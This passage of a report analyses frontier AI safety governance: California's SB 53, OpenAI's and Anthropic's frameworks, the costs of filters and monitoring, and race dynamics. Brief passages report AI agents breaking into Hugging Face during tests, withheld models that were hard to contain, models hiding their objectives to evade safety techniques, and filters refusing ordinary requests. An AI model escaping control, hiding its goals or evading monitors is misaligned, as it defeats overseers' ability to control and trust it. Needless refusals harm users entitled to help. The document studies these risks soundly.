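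SB 53 may therefore influence companies more through shareholder suits in Delaware than through its own penalties. SolarWinds' directors won partly because nobody could show that the company had broken a law. In California, an AI company that ignores its published framework now breaks the law, and if its directors knew, shareholders have a much stronger claim that the board failed in its oversight. Boeing's settlement of an oversight suit was almost 80 times the largest fine under American frontier AI laws. No court has yet tested this argument against an AI developer, and it applies only to promises in the document that counts as the company's framework under SB 53.

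### Why Anthropic and OpenAI wrote separate documents

Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate document for legal compliance. Shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. OpenAI says its Frontier Governance Framework serves as its framework under California law and as the public summary of the framework it needs under the EU Code.

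Both companies give similar reasons. Anthropic wants its voluntary policy to reflect what it thinks best practice should be, even where that exceeds or differs from the law. OpenAI describes the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. It says the newer document applies that approach to specific regulations.

This argument is reasonable, because a company that risked a fine for every ambitious promise would soon make fewer of them. OpenAI also could not have used its *Preparedness Framework* unchanged, because SB 53 covers much smaller disasters than the framework does.

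Critics see the separation as a way to limit what a regulator can enforce. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it said developers would have to be publicly accountable for the commitments in their frameworks "or face monetary penalties". If the most demanding commitments are in a different document, the penalties may not apply to them.

### OpenAI's two frameworks compared

| Subject | *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) | *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) |
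|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Main risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
| Most dangerous level | Critical: halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Tier 3: no express rule to halt development |
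| Release | Safeguards must sufficiently minimise the risk | Remaining risk must be within acceptable levels |
| Internal use | Safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model at the High level for cyberattacks | Covers internal use in some cases, where a model might get around oversight |
| Rivals' conduct | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards, on stated conditions | No equivalent clause |
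| Final decision | The chief executive or a designee; the board can reverse it | Refers to the *Preparedness Framework* |
| Changes | The chief executive or a designee decides | Material changes go to the SSC and the Irish board; OpenAI publishes its reasons within 30 days |

The newer document is narrower in some ways, but it covers more kinds of risk and much smaller disasters than the *Preparedness Framework*, and it has no clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards because a rival has. It also commits OpenAI to decide every six months whether the safety report on its most capable models needs updating. SB 53's 30-day publication rule prevents OpenAI from changing the newer document quietly, but the rule does not clearly apply to the *Preparedness Framework*.

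It is weaker on what OpenAI must do when a model is dangerous. Its descriptions of Tier 3 for biology and cyberattacks nearly match those of the Critical level, but it omits the duty to halt development. OpenAI says a model "may be approved" for further development and internal use when the remaining risk is acceptable. A regulator could argue that OpenAI must otherwise stop, but this is much less clear than an instruction to halt.

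The difference mattered in August 2026, when OpenAI paused only part of its development work because Astra might be Critical. Anyone who believed the partial pause fell short of the duty to halt would have struggled to bring a case under SB 53. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by departing from the *Preparedness Framework*'s safeguards for internal use, which OpenAI denied. A similar case would be difficult to bring under the newer document, which has no matching requirement.

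Many of the document's commitments are also worded so loosely that they would be hard to breach. OpenAI promises "appropriate" mitigations and says it "may" seek advice from outside experts. In the case of the failed filter, it would have to withhold the model if the remaining risk were unacceptable, but OpenAI itself judges what is acceptable. A regulator could show a breach more easily if the document set a maximum failure rate for filters.

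The voluntary documents still matter legally, and the critics' reading goes too far if it treats them as meaningless. SB 53 bans misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk in general, not only about whether it follows its designated framework. California could probably act if OpenAI falsely claimed to have followed the *Preparedness Framework*. Anthropic's investors could also sue if they relied on a false statement about its voluntary policy. But companies are liable under these rules for misdescribing what they did, so a company that openly abandoned a voluntary promise, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause, would face much less legal risk.

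SB 53 allows a company to include its strongest promises in the document it has to follow. OpenAI's directors could ask management to add the duty to halt development at Tier 3, and Anthropic's could ask to add the approval rule for marginal risk. Management would probably object that this would make the company easier to fine, but the fines are so small that directors could fairly ask what other concerns management had.

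## What safety measures cost and how the cost is weighed

Following a safety framework can cost a company far more than the fine for breaking one. The company may have to pay for extra computing, security and staff, refuse some harmless requests, and delay or withhold a model, and it may lose contracts. Nearly all the published figures on these costs come from OpenAI and Anthropic, and outsiders can rarely check them. Both companies have reason to make safety look expensive, since that suggests commitment, but also to tell investors it is cheap.

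### Computing power and refused requests

A filter or monitor is usually an AI system itself, so it needs computing power whenever the main model runs. Compute overhead is this extra computing as a share of what the main model uses on its own.

Early in 2025 Anthropic described its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check users' requests and the model's answers for help with dangerous weapons. It trains them on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In Anthropic's tests, the filters cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%. They also added 23.7% to computing costs and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary users' requests.

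These costs are larger than they look. If a service handled 100 million requests a day, refusing another 0.38% of them would mean 380,000 more refusals daily. Many would probably affect biologists and doctors, whose honest questions most resemble dangerous ones. The extra computing could also eliminate a company's profit. Mowshowitz cites Bloomberg figures that put Anthropic's adjusted operating margin at 11% in the third quarter of 2026. If a company with that margin spent half its revenue on computing, a 24% rise in its computing costs would cause a loss.

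Anthropic therefore looked for filters that needed less computing. One approach reuses calculations the main model has already made, either by reading its internal activity or by retraining only its final layers to recognise harmful content. The best version added only as much computing as a single layer of the model, and Anthropic found that it detected harmful content slightly better than a separate filter with an overhead of about 25%. The company cautioned that no one should rely on that result until the filter has been tested against attackers who adapt to it.

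In January 2026 Anthropic reported that a newer system added only about 1% to computing costs and refused 0.05% of ordinary requests. The system runs a cheap check on every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a more expensive filter. For example, if the check adds 0.5% to the cost of every exchange and the filter adds 25% to the cost of the 2% it examines, the total increase is 1%.

OpenAI's new monitoring also works in stages, but it checks for misbehaviour by the model rather than by customers. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing being monitored, though this varies a lot between types of work. The overhead may be higher than that of Anthropic's filter because the investigators read an agent's whole sequence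 of actions, which can be very long.

The 20% overhead applies only to the computing that OpenAI monitors. Epoch AI, a research group, reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026. Monitoring a tenth of that computing would cost about $1 billion a year, and monitoring half would cost about $5 billion. OpenAI has said it will not bill customers for the monitoring, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. The cost therefore reduces its profits or the computing it has left for other work.

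### Delay, security and staff

Delaying a new model costs a company the extra revenue the model would have earned, because customers can keep buying the old one. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. If a new model would have raised that by 4%, an invented figure, a six-week delay would cost roughly $310 million. The true loss could be larger if customers left for good, or smaller if they bought later.

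OpenAI's slowdown of its Astra model in August 2026 may have been the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of its hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. Engineers had to isolate risky work from the internet, remove shared services that an agent might attack, and examine each type of work before restarting it. In mid-August, a significant number of Astra jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems.

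The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* (2026) reports figures OpenAI published on where its computing went. In the week after OpenAI restricted Astra, the chips assigned to models in Astra's class fell by 59.2%. Other models received 17.2% more, which offset about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that total use in the work OpenAI analysed fell by only about 2%.

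Restricting one model therefore costs less than it first appears, because the company can use the chips for other models. The Next Web suggests that the restriction may also have achieved less than it seemed to, since the computing only moved. But if Astra was the main danger, moving chips to weaker models was sensible. The figures cover a single week and leave out the value of the time OpenAI lost on Astra.

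Such delays may become more common. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects the pace of AI progress to depend increasingly on confidence in monitoring, and he thinks monitoring is getting harder as models learn to manipulate their own reasoning.

The cost of safety staff is hard to separate from other staff costs, because an engineer who secures a research system often also keeps it running. Besides salaries, a company pays for the AI computing its researchers use. By mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of it a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. At that rate, a hundred safety researchers working 250 days a year would use about $15 million of computing. That is much less than a delay would cost, so a company that cuts its safety team to save money is probably cutting one of its cheaper measures.

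### Withheld models

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, was too dangerous for general release. It offered the model to about a dozen partners, then to some 40 more organisations, so they could find and fix flaws in important software. In June it extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and health care providers, according to *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026).

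A company that restricts a release gives up most of the market but keeps some customers and can learn how they use the model. The loss may also be temporary. Anthropic expected many other companies might have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, so it was mainly giving up the sales it could have made during its lead.

Anthropic went further with an internal system it calls Model 2, which it did not plan to release and which appears to be more powerful than Mythos, Axios reported in August in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In November, Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported that both companies had models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely.

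Nobody outside the companies can reliably estimate what these decisions cost, because the lost sales can't be observed and a company might also keep a model in-house because it is a research prototype or costs too much to run. The company can still benefit from an unreleased model by using it to write code and speed up research. Keeping the model in-house spares the public the dangers of open access, but the model itself could still misbehave. Anthropic said in response to Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

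### The dispute with the Pentagon

The clearest case of a company losing a customer over its safety positions is Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense). The department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused because that would include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump announced a ban on Anthropic's products across the federal government, and the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers it considers a threat to national security.

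Anthropic challenged the designation in court. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that a federal district court largely sided with the company in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals court panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

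Anthropic's 2025 contract with the department was worth up to $200 million, little more than a day's revenue at the company's rate in the third quarter of 2026. A board estimating the cost of the refusal would have needed to count far more than the contract, because the order covered every federal agency and the designation could also put off private customers, especially those that sell to the military.

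The dispute was about how customers may use a model, not about a capability threshold, so it is weak evidence of what a safety framework costs. Part of the cost also came from the government's reaction. A different administration might have accepted the refusal and bought from another company.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic described some of these costs in the risk factors of its S-1, the section that tells potential investors what could go wrong. Risk factors are useful evidence because, as The State of AI points out, managers make these statements under legal liability, whereas Anthropic's general warnings about AI had done the company little harm and even helped its brand. But lawyers include every plausible danger because a company is harder to sue over a loss it warned about. So a risk factor shows that management considers a loss possible, not that it is likely.

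Nolan counts about 94 pages of risk factors in the filing's roughly 300. Anthropic warns of "significant reputational harm" from the Pentagon dispute, however the court cases end. It says customers may delay purchases, decide not to buy, or demand extra protection in their contracts. More broadly, government actions and attitudes towards the company could reduce its revenue and disrupt its business, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

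Other risk factors concern the harm that too little safety work could cause. Anthropic says its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its safety research, so a misaligned model could damage both. It adds that models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment may decline. These risks would give investors reason to want more spending on monitoring.

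Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's S-1 as playing down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to pay real costs for safety. The filing does mention "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but a company can admit to a danger without telling investors how much profit it would give up to reduce it. Anthropic could afford to spend a lot on safety. Mowshowitz estimates that it has $131 billion on hand, though he also estimates that it has committed roughly $800 billion to buying computing.

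Some investors want to know more about this trade-off. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised them to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what Anthropic earns from its best models. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the shares less because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. If they did, the company would pay more to raise money.

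### What safety measures can save

The Hugging Face attack is the best evidence that safety measures can save more than they cost. OpenAI had left its monitoring off during those tests because it underestimated what the model could do, according to Pachocki's account in Constantin. Leaving it off saved perhaps a fifth of the computing the tests used, but the attack contributed to the two-week training pause and the costly security work.

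The comparison is not quite fair, because Astra's test results caused part of the slowdown and OpenAI would have needed better security anyway. OpenAI's estimate that monitoring would have caught the attack in time also relies on a system the company improved after learning what to look for. Still, the tests used a small part of OpenAI's computing power, so monitoring them would almost certainly have been worth the cost.

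Safety measures can also reduce what a company might owe after a disaster. Anthropic warns in its S-1 that no single insurer could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, and that the whole insurance industry might not be able to either. A company with too little insurance has to pay from its own assets, which gives it a strong reason to be careful. But it cannot pay more than it owns, and victims would bear the remaining losses. A court also might not hold a developer responsible for what a terrorist did with its model.

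Customers' trust is the benefit companies mention most and the hardest to measure. Morningstar calls safety central to Anthropic's brand, and The State of AI describes an employee, Coxon, who joined the company in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. That reputation may save money on recruiting when skilled researchers are scarce. There is less evidence that it wins customers. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, so the Pentagon dispute did not drive most of them away. But growth slowed, and Mowshowitz attributes this partly to customers' dislike of recent models, which suggests that they cared at least as much about quality as about safety.

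Compliance is probably the smallest saving from safety measures. A company that already tests its models and keeps good records can reuse that work to meet requirements in California and the EU and, from 2028, to satisfy an auditor in Illinois. But Anthropic and OpenAI still had to write separate documents for regulators, and the American fines they might avoid are very small.

### One measure that passes and fails

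The same safety measure can be a bad investment for a company and a good one for society. In a hypothetical example, a measure costs $700 million, with $300 million coming from a delayed launch and $400 million from computing, a 20% overhead on $2 billion of monitored work. The measure lowers the chance of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points, for instance from 0.2% to 0.1%.

The expected saving is the loss from a disaster multiplied by the reduction in its chance.

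| | For the company | For society |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the disaster happens | $500 billion | $2 trillion |
| Expected saving | $500 million | $2 billion |
| Cost of the measure | $700 million | $700 million |
| Result | Fails by $200 million | Passes by $1.3 billion |
| Smallest reduction in risk that would justify the cost | 0.14 percentage points | 0.035 percentage points |

Shareholders who care only about their investment would reject the measure, while directors who must put a public mission first would accept it. Neither group would be mistaken. They agree about the cost and the risk but count different losses, because shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, while the harm to everyone else has no such limit. The law allows directors at both Anthropic and OpenAI to accept the cost, and OpenAI's directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests in safety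 decisions.

Whether the measure is worthwhile for the company depends heavily on how much of its value a disaster would destroy. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in the last funding round before its share sale, so a $500 billion loss would be about half its value. If the disaster wiped out the whole company, the expected saving would be $965 million, and even selfish shareholders should want the measure. If investigators could never trace the disaster to the company's model, shareholders might lose almost nothing. Better methods of tracing misuse could therefore give companies a financial reason to be safer.

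The table also simplifies society's costs. If a delay sends customers to a rival, most of the company's lost revenue is not a loss to society. But a medical researcher who has to wait for a better model may lose something valuable that never appears in the company's accounts. A board that uses the larger figure for harm should also try to count such lost benefits.

### A probability nobody can measure well

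The 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk is the least certain number in the example. To confirm that a measure had cut the risk from 0.2% to 0.1% per launch, researchers would have to observe more than 20,000 launches with it and as many without it. But the leading companies release only a few major models a year, and each model differs from the one before.

Companies can instead build an estimate from smaller parts. Testers know that attackers get a usable answer past the failed filter about one time in twenty. The board would also need to estimate how many people would try to build a weapon, how many of them could use the answer, and how much harm they would cause. If each guess might be three times too high or too low, the final estimate could be wrong by a factor of 27. The two break-even points in the example differ by only a factor of four, so an error that large could lead both shareholders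 and mission-bound directors to accept the measure, or both to reject it.

Published risk estimates do not help directors much in weighing these costs. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. A director cannot calculate an expected loss by multiplying a rating of "low" by a figure such as $500 billion. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, but this estimate covers the whole technology over an unstated period and cannot show how much one filter would change the risk.

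Whoever supplies the probability can therefore decide the result. A manager who wants to launch could choose 0.03 percentage points and a worried safety researcher could choose 0.3, and the directors would have little basis for preferring either. The directors should ask both for the smallest reduction in risk that would change the recommendation, as in the table's last row, and then discuss whether the evidence puts the measure clearly above or below that threshold. If the evidence does neither, the calculation has not settled the matter, and presenting a precise figure would hide that.

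### Fixed limits instead of a price

A company can avoid this calculation by setting a limit in advance and refusing to relax it for revenue. For example, it might decide never to launch a model if expert attackers get past its biological filter more than one time in a thousand. The failed filter lets attackers through 50 times as often as that limit allows, so the company would delay the launch, whatever the cost.

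A limit of this kind relies on something testers can measure. The company sets it before anyone has promised customers a launch date, which makes it harder for managers to argue for an exception. Employees can plan with the limit in mind, and an outsider who sees the test results can tell whether the company stayed within it.

Anthropic's refusal to drop its two restrictions for the Pentagon shows that a company can keep a fixed limit under heavy financial pressure. The restrictions were unusually clear, since a contract either allows autonomous weapons or does not. Anthropic's promise to pause when its protections were inadequate required much more judgment, and Anthropic dropped it. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* notes that Anthropic abandoned the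 promise in the same month that it raised $30 billion. The timing does not prove that investors asked for the change, but it shows how much money was at stake.

Critics of fixed limits can fairly object that the numbers are arbitrary, since nobody has shown that one failure in a thousand is safe or that one in five hundred is unsafe. A limit can also force a company to spend huge sums on a tiny improvement while it neglects a larger danger that no limit covers. And when a launch depends on passing a test, staff have a reason to choose an easier one.

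Cost-benefit analysis avoids some of these problems but raises a moral one. It treats deaths among the public as a loss that enough revenue could outweigh, even though the people at risk never agreed to this and most would receive little of the revenue. Averages are also a poor guide to disasters that happen only once. An airline insurer can recover its losses from one crash over thousands of safe flights, but a society destroyed by a catastrophe cannot recover.

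Britain's safety regulator combines the two approaches for dangerous industries. It generally treats a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public, whatever the benefits. Below that limit, a company must keep reducing the risk until the next measure would cost grossly more than the reduction in risk is worth.

An AI company's board could do something similar by setting a maximum failure rate for each important safeguard and requiring managers to justify every further measure they reject. In the invented example, the board would adopt the $700 million measure because its expected benefit to society is $2 billion. It would probably do so even if the measure reduced the risk by only 0.02 percentage points, because the expected benefit would then be $400 million, and a cost less than twice that is hard to call grossly disproportionate.

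## Whether one company can afford to be more careful than its rivals

Managers may object to a safeguard even if the board concludes that it is worth its cost to society. They may argue that if the company waits, a less careful rival will take its customers and its lead, and the public will be no safer. Anthropic used a version of this argument in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause. A simple model from game theory helps show when the argument holds.

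### A race between two companies

Suppose two companies are each deciding whether to build their next model carefully or fast. If they move at the same speed, they split the market and each gets a payoff of 3 in arbitrary units. If only one goes fast, it gets 5 and the careful company gets 1. Each company that goes fast also makes a disaster more likely, which lowers both companies' expected payoffs by *d*.

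| One company's result | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| It is careful | 3 | 1 − *d* |
| It is fast | 5 − *d* | 3 − 2*d* |

Going fast changes the company's result from 3 to 5 − *d* if its rival is careful, and from 1 − *d* to 3 − 2*d* if its rival is fast. The gain is 2 − *d* either way, so the company does better by going fast whenever *d* is below 2.

When *d* is between 0 and 2, both companies rush and each gets 3 − 2*d*, although each would get 3 if both were careful. If *d* is 1, each gets 1. A company that slowed down alone would get 0 while its rival got 4. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

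When *d* is above 2, a company does better by being careful even if its rival is reckless. If *d* is 3, for example, a company facing a fast rival gets −2 by being careful and −3 by being fast too. The managers' objection fails in this case because a second fast company would make a bad outcome worse.

Directors could also disagree about *d* because they count different losses. In the earlier example of a $700 million safeguard, a disaster cost society four times as much as it cost the company. A board that put *d* at 1 by counting only its own company's losses might put it at 4 if it counted everyone's.

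The game changes if a second rushing company adds no danger, so that each company loses *d* whether one or both rush. Against a rival that rushes, a company then gets 1 − *d* by being careful and 3 − *d* by rushing, so rushing is better however large *d* is. Against a careful rival, being careful is still better when *d* is above 2. Two companies that both fear a disaster would then be careful if they trusted each other and rush otherwise.

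This second version is closer to Anthropic's view. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, defended the policy change by describing a case where rivals go ahead and Anthropic is "not actually contributing any additional risk to the ecosystem" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*).

Whether he is right probably depends on the danger. A terrorist who wants help with a weapon may need only one poorly protected model, so a second one might add little risk. But accidents can happen at each company separately. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests, and another company running similar tests would have added to the chance of such a failure. The race argument is therefore weaker for models that escape control than for models that people misuse.

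### More rivals and better information

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race between teams to build powerful AI. Teams differ in skill, and each chooses how cautious to be. Caution slows a team down, and the chance of disaster depends on how cautious the winner was. In the model, adding teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks helps a team more than skill does. Hostility between teams can also increase it, because each team then has more to lose if another wins.

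More surprisingly, they find that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own capabilities and each other's. A team that knows it is slightly behind can work out how much caution it would have to give up to get ahead.

This result is awkward for anyone who wants AI companies to be more open. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But the model concerns information about capabilities, and evidence that a rival has strong safeguards could calm a race, as it would in the second version of the game.

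### The commitment Anthropic dropped

In its early policies, Anthropic publicly promised not to build or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless protections kept the risk acceptable. Readers could reasonably conclude that Anthropic would stop if the protections were not ready.

Anthropic's policy always allowed an exception to its restrictions, and Williams and Freund trace how it widened. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen the restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Under the second version, from October 2024, Anthropic might lower its protections if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and invest significantly in persuading the US government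 to regulate.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 24 February 2026, removed the language that implied a pause. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table summarises three of the thresholds in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
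|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its current filters, access controls and security | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend protections at least as strong to more uses, and advise policymakers | Make the same argument for well-funded groups, probably with security against theft by states |
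| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work, test alignment and publish the findings | Make a strong argument that even users backed by leading states, and the company's own staff, could not use the model to cause a catastrophe |

The gap between what Anthropic recommends and what it says it will do widens as the models become more dangerous. Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation for the first threshold. For the third, it promises a programme of work but not that the work will make the model safe enough.

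The change also reversed Anthropic's starting point for future protections, as Williams and Freund explain. The company used to start with strong ones and could lower them if rivals did not match them. It now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. It did not lower any protection already in place.

### Why Karnofsky wanted the change

Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the original idea in 2023 and later led the rewriting of the policy. He is well informed but not neutral, because he works for Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) gives several reasons and stresses that the views are his own.

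Karnofsky thought the old policy's higher levels were out of reach. Most people understood them to require security against state-backed thieves, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would need it within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build that security in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting models so tightly that the effect would be similar. RAND, a research organisation that grades the security of AI systems, describes its highest level as "currently not possible".

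Karnofsky also doubted that a pause would persuade anyone else to act. Anthropic's tests had not shown whether biological risk was low or high. He expects companies to spend a long time in this "grey zone", where a pause would look like a false alarm.

Karnofsky's third reason is the most useful to directors. Staff knew that if they declared a model over one of the higher thresholds, the old policy would require a pause or slowdown that could badly damage the company. Karnofsky, a senior adviser, felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He does not think this led Anthropic to make any unreasonable judgments, but he was admitting that commercial consequences weighed on what should have been a technical finding.

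That admission supports a different remedy at least as well. If staff cannot fairly judge whether a threshold has been crossed when the answer might stop the company, the company could have an outsider judge and still stop if the threshold is crossed. Anthropic would object that few organisations could do this work, which was probably true in February 2026.

Karnofsky believes safety goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. Anthropic's filters to stop its models from helping with weapons needed cooperation from many departments with other priorities, and he doubts they would have become as strong without the company's safety policy. He now wants the most risk reduction per unit of "business pain", because staff may be tempted to follow the wording of burdensome rules with modest benefits and ignore their purpose. But this approach gives directors no limit on how much risk can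 remain.

Karnofsky's political argument has become outdated faster than his others. In February he assumed that governments had little interest in slowing AI down. Seven months later the UN Security Council held its first meeting focused on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, and by the end of November the leaders of both OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for limits. Karnofsky had allowed that a unilateral pause might become the best option in future, but he objected to promising one in advance.

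### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Williams and Freund were rather negative about the new policy at first but became more positive after studying it. They think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A report that called the risk unacceptable but justified a release would also alarm the public less than a pause would. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to one the company would not follow.

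They also note that keeping the old commitment and using its exception when necessary would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its added risk was small even when it was not. The new policy has the same flaw because it still allows that argument.

Their sharpest criticism is that Anthropic did not follow its own reasoning far enough. If one company cannot be safe alone, the solution is regulation, and they think Anthropic did less to obtain it than its argument warranted. They also suggest promises Anthropic could have kept whatever its rivals did, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

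Other critics care more about trust. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to drop it, but that people who break promises should be held accountable. Mowshowitz takes a similar view, crediting Anthropic with announcing the change before it needed to use it, but arguing that the company had benefited from letting people believe its commitment was firmer than it was.

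The record mostly supports them. Anthropic did not break a contract, because the policy always allowed revisions and contained an exception. But Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new version, agreed that the company's early text and many of its employees had presented the commitments as much more ironclad than they were, and he included himself in the criticism. He also said that discussion of something like the new approach was widely visible to staff by January 2025. For about a year, outsiders relied on a commitment that people inside the company were working to replace. Mowshowitz learned that the board approved the change only "very recently" before its announcement.

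He also points out that under the new policy, Anthropic can reach a threshold before any other developer and continue, whereas the second version's exception applied only if another developer had already passed the threshold or was about to.

### What companies promise about their rivals

A competitor clause makes a company's safeguards depend on what other companies do. It can allow weaker protections when rivals are careless, or require stronger ones when they are careful.

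| Company | When the clause applies | What the company may or must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It has a model over its threshold for automated research, or soon will, and clear evidence that no rival is close | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Anthropic | It has strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed the rivals' overall protection, and delay as needed to do so |
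| Anthropic | A rival has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay |
| OpenAI | It has rigorously confirmed that a rival has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards | It may adjust its own safeguards if this does not meaningfully increase overall risk, it says so publicly, and it stays more protective than the rival |
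| Google DeepMind | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | Its adoption of its own protocols may depend on theirs |

Anthropic's clauses mostly strengthen its protections, but they do not cover the most likely situation, a close race in which several companies are careful and one is not. Anthropic would then have neither a clear lead nor evidence that every rival was careful, so the first two clauses would not require it to delay. It could still choose to pause, and says it would strongly consider doing so.

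OpenAI's clause, by contrast, permits weaker safeguards. Its conditions are fairly demanding, however, and the requirement that OpenAI stay more protective than the rival should stop two companies from taking turns undercutting each other. That requirement would work less well against a rival with almost no safeguards, because OpenAI could weaken its own a great deal and still be more protective.

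Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework has the loosest wording. It does not specify how many other developers must fall short, or by how much, before the company may do less on safety. Meta's 2025 framework has a similar effect without a separate clause. It counts a model as dangerous only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so Meta's model could fall below the threshold if a rival had an equally dangerous one.

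### How every company can pass and the risk stay high

Suppose five companies each offer a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, and none has a reliable filter. Suppose also that the chance of a catastrophic attack is 2% a year if at least one of these models is available, and close to zero if none is.

If the first company withdrew its model, an attacker would use one of the other four, so the chance would stay at 2%. The company concludes that its marginal risk is zero and keeps selling. The other four make the same calculation, so all five pass a marginal-risk test while the public still faces the full 2% chance.

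Each company's arithmetic is correct, but each treats the other four companies' models as fixed, even though those companies are using its model as their excuse. A better test would be to estimate the risk if every company relying on the same argument withdrew its model. In this example that risk is zero, so all five would fail.

Risk can also build up in small steps. If each company allows a new model to add up to 0.3 percentage points to the risk from existing models, ten releases can raise the total by three points even though every company stays within its limit.

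The company in the lead has the weakest case for using marginal risk, because it can't point to a rival model that is equally dangerous. Until rivals matched the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview, for example, Anthropic would have been responsible for most of the danger added by an open release. Its decision to restrict the release was consistent with this reasoning.

Anthropic's policy partly addresses this problem. Its Risk Reports must state the absolute risk, and the company needs consent from its board and trustees when marginal risk plays a major role. Directors who receive such a report should ask whether a rival's report relies on Anthropic's models in the same way, because if it does, neither company has shown that its release is harmless.

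### What happened when companies slowed down

Karnofsky did not believe any leading company would pause or slow down significantly because of a policy like Anthropic's. But OpenAI restricted its work on Astra for several weeks in August 2026, which partly contradicts his view.

According to Stanciuc's *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (2026), Altman told the council in September that competition did not excuse rash decisions, and that OpenAI had slowed down alone before and would do so again. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in a later essay that the company had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost". They did not quantify that cost.

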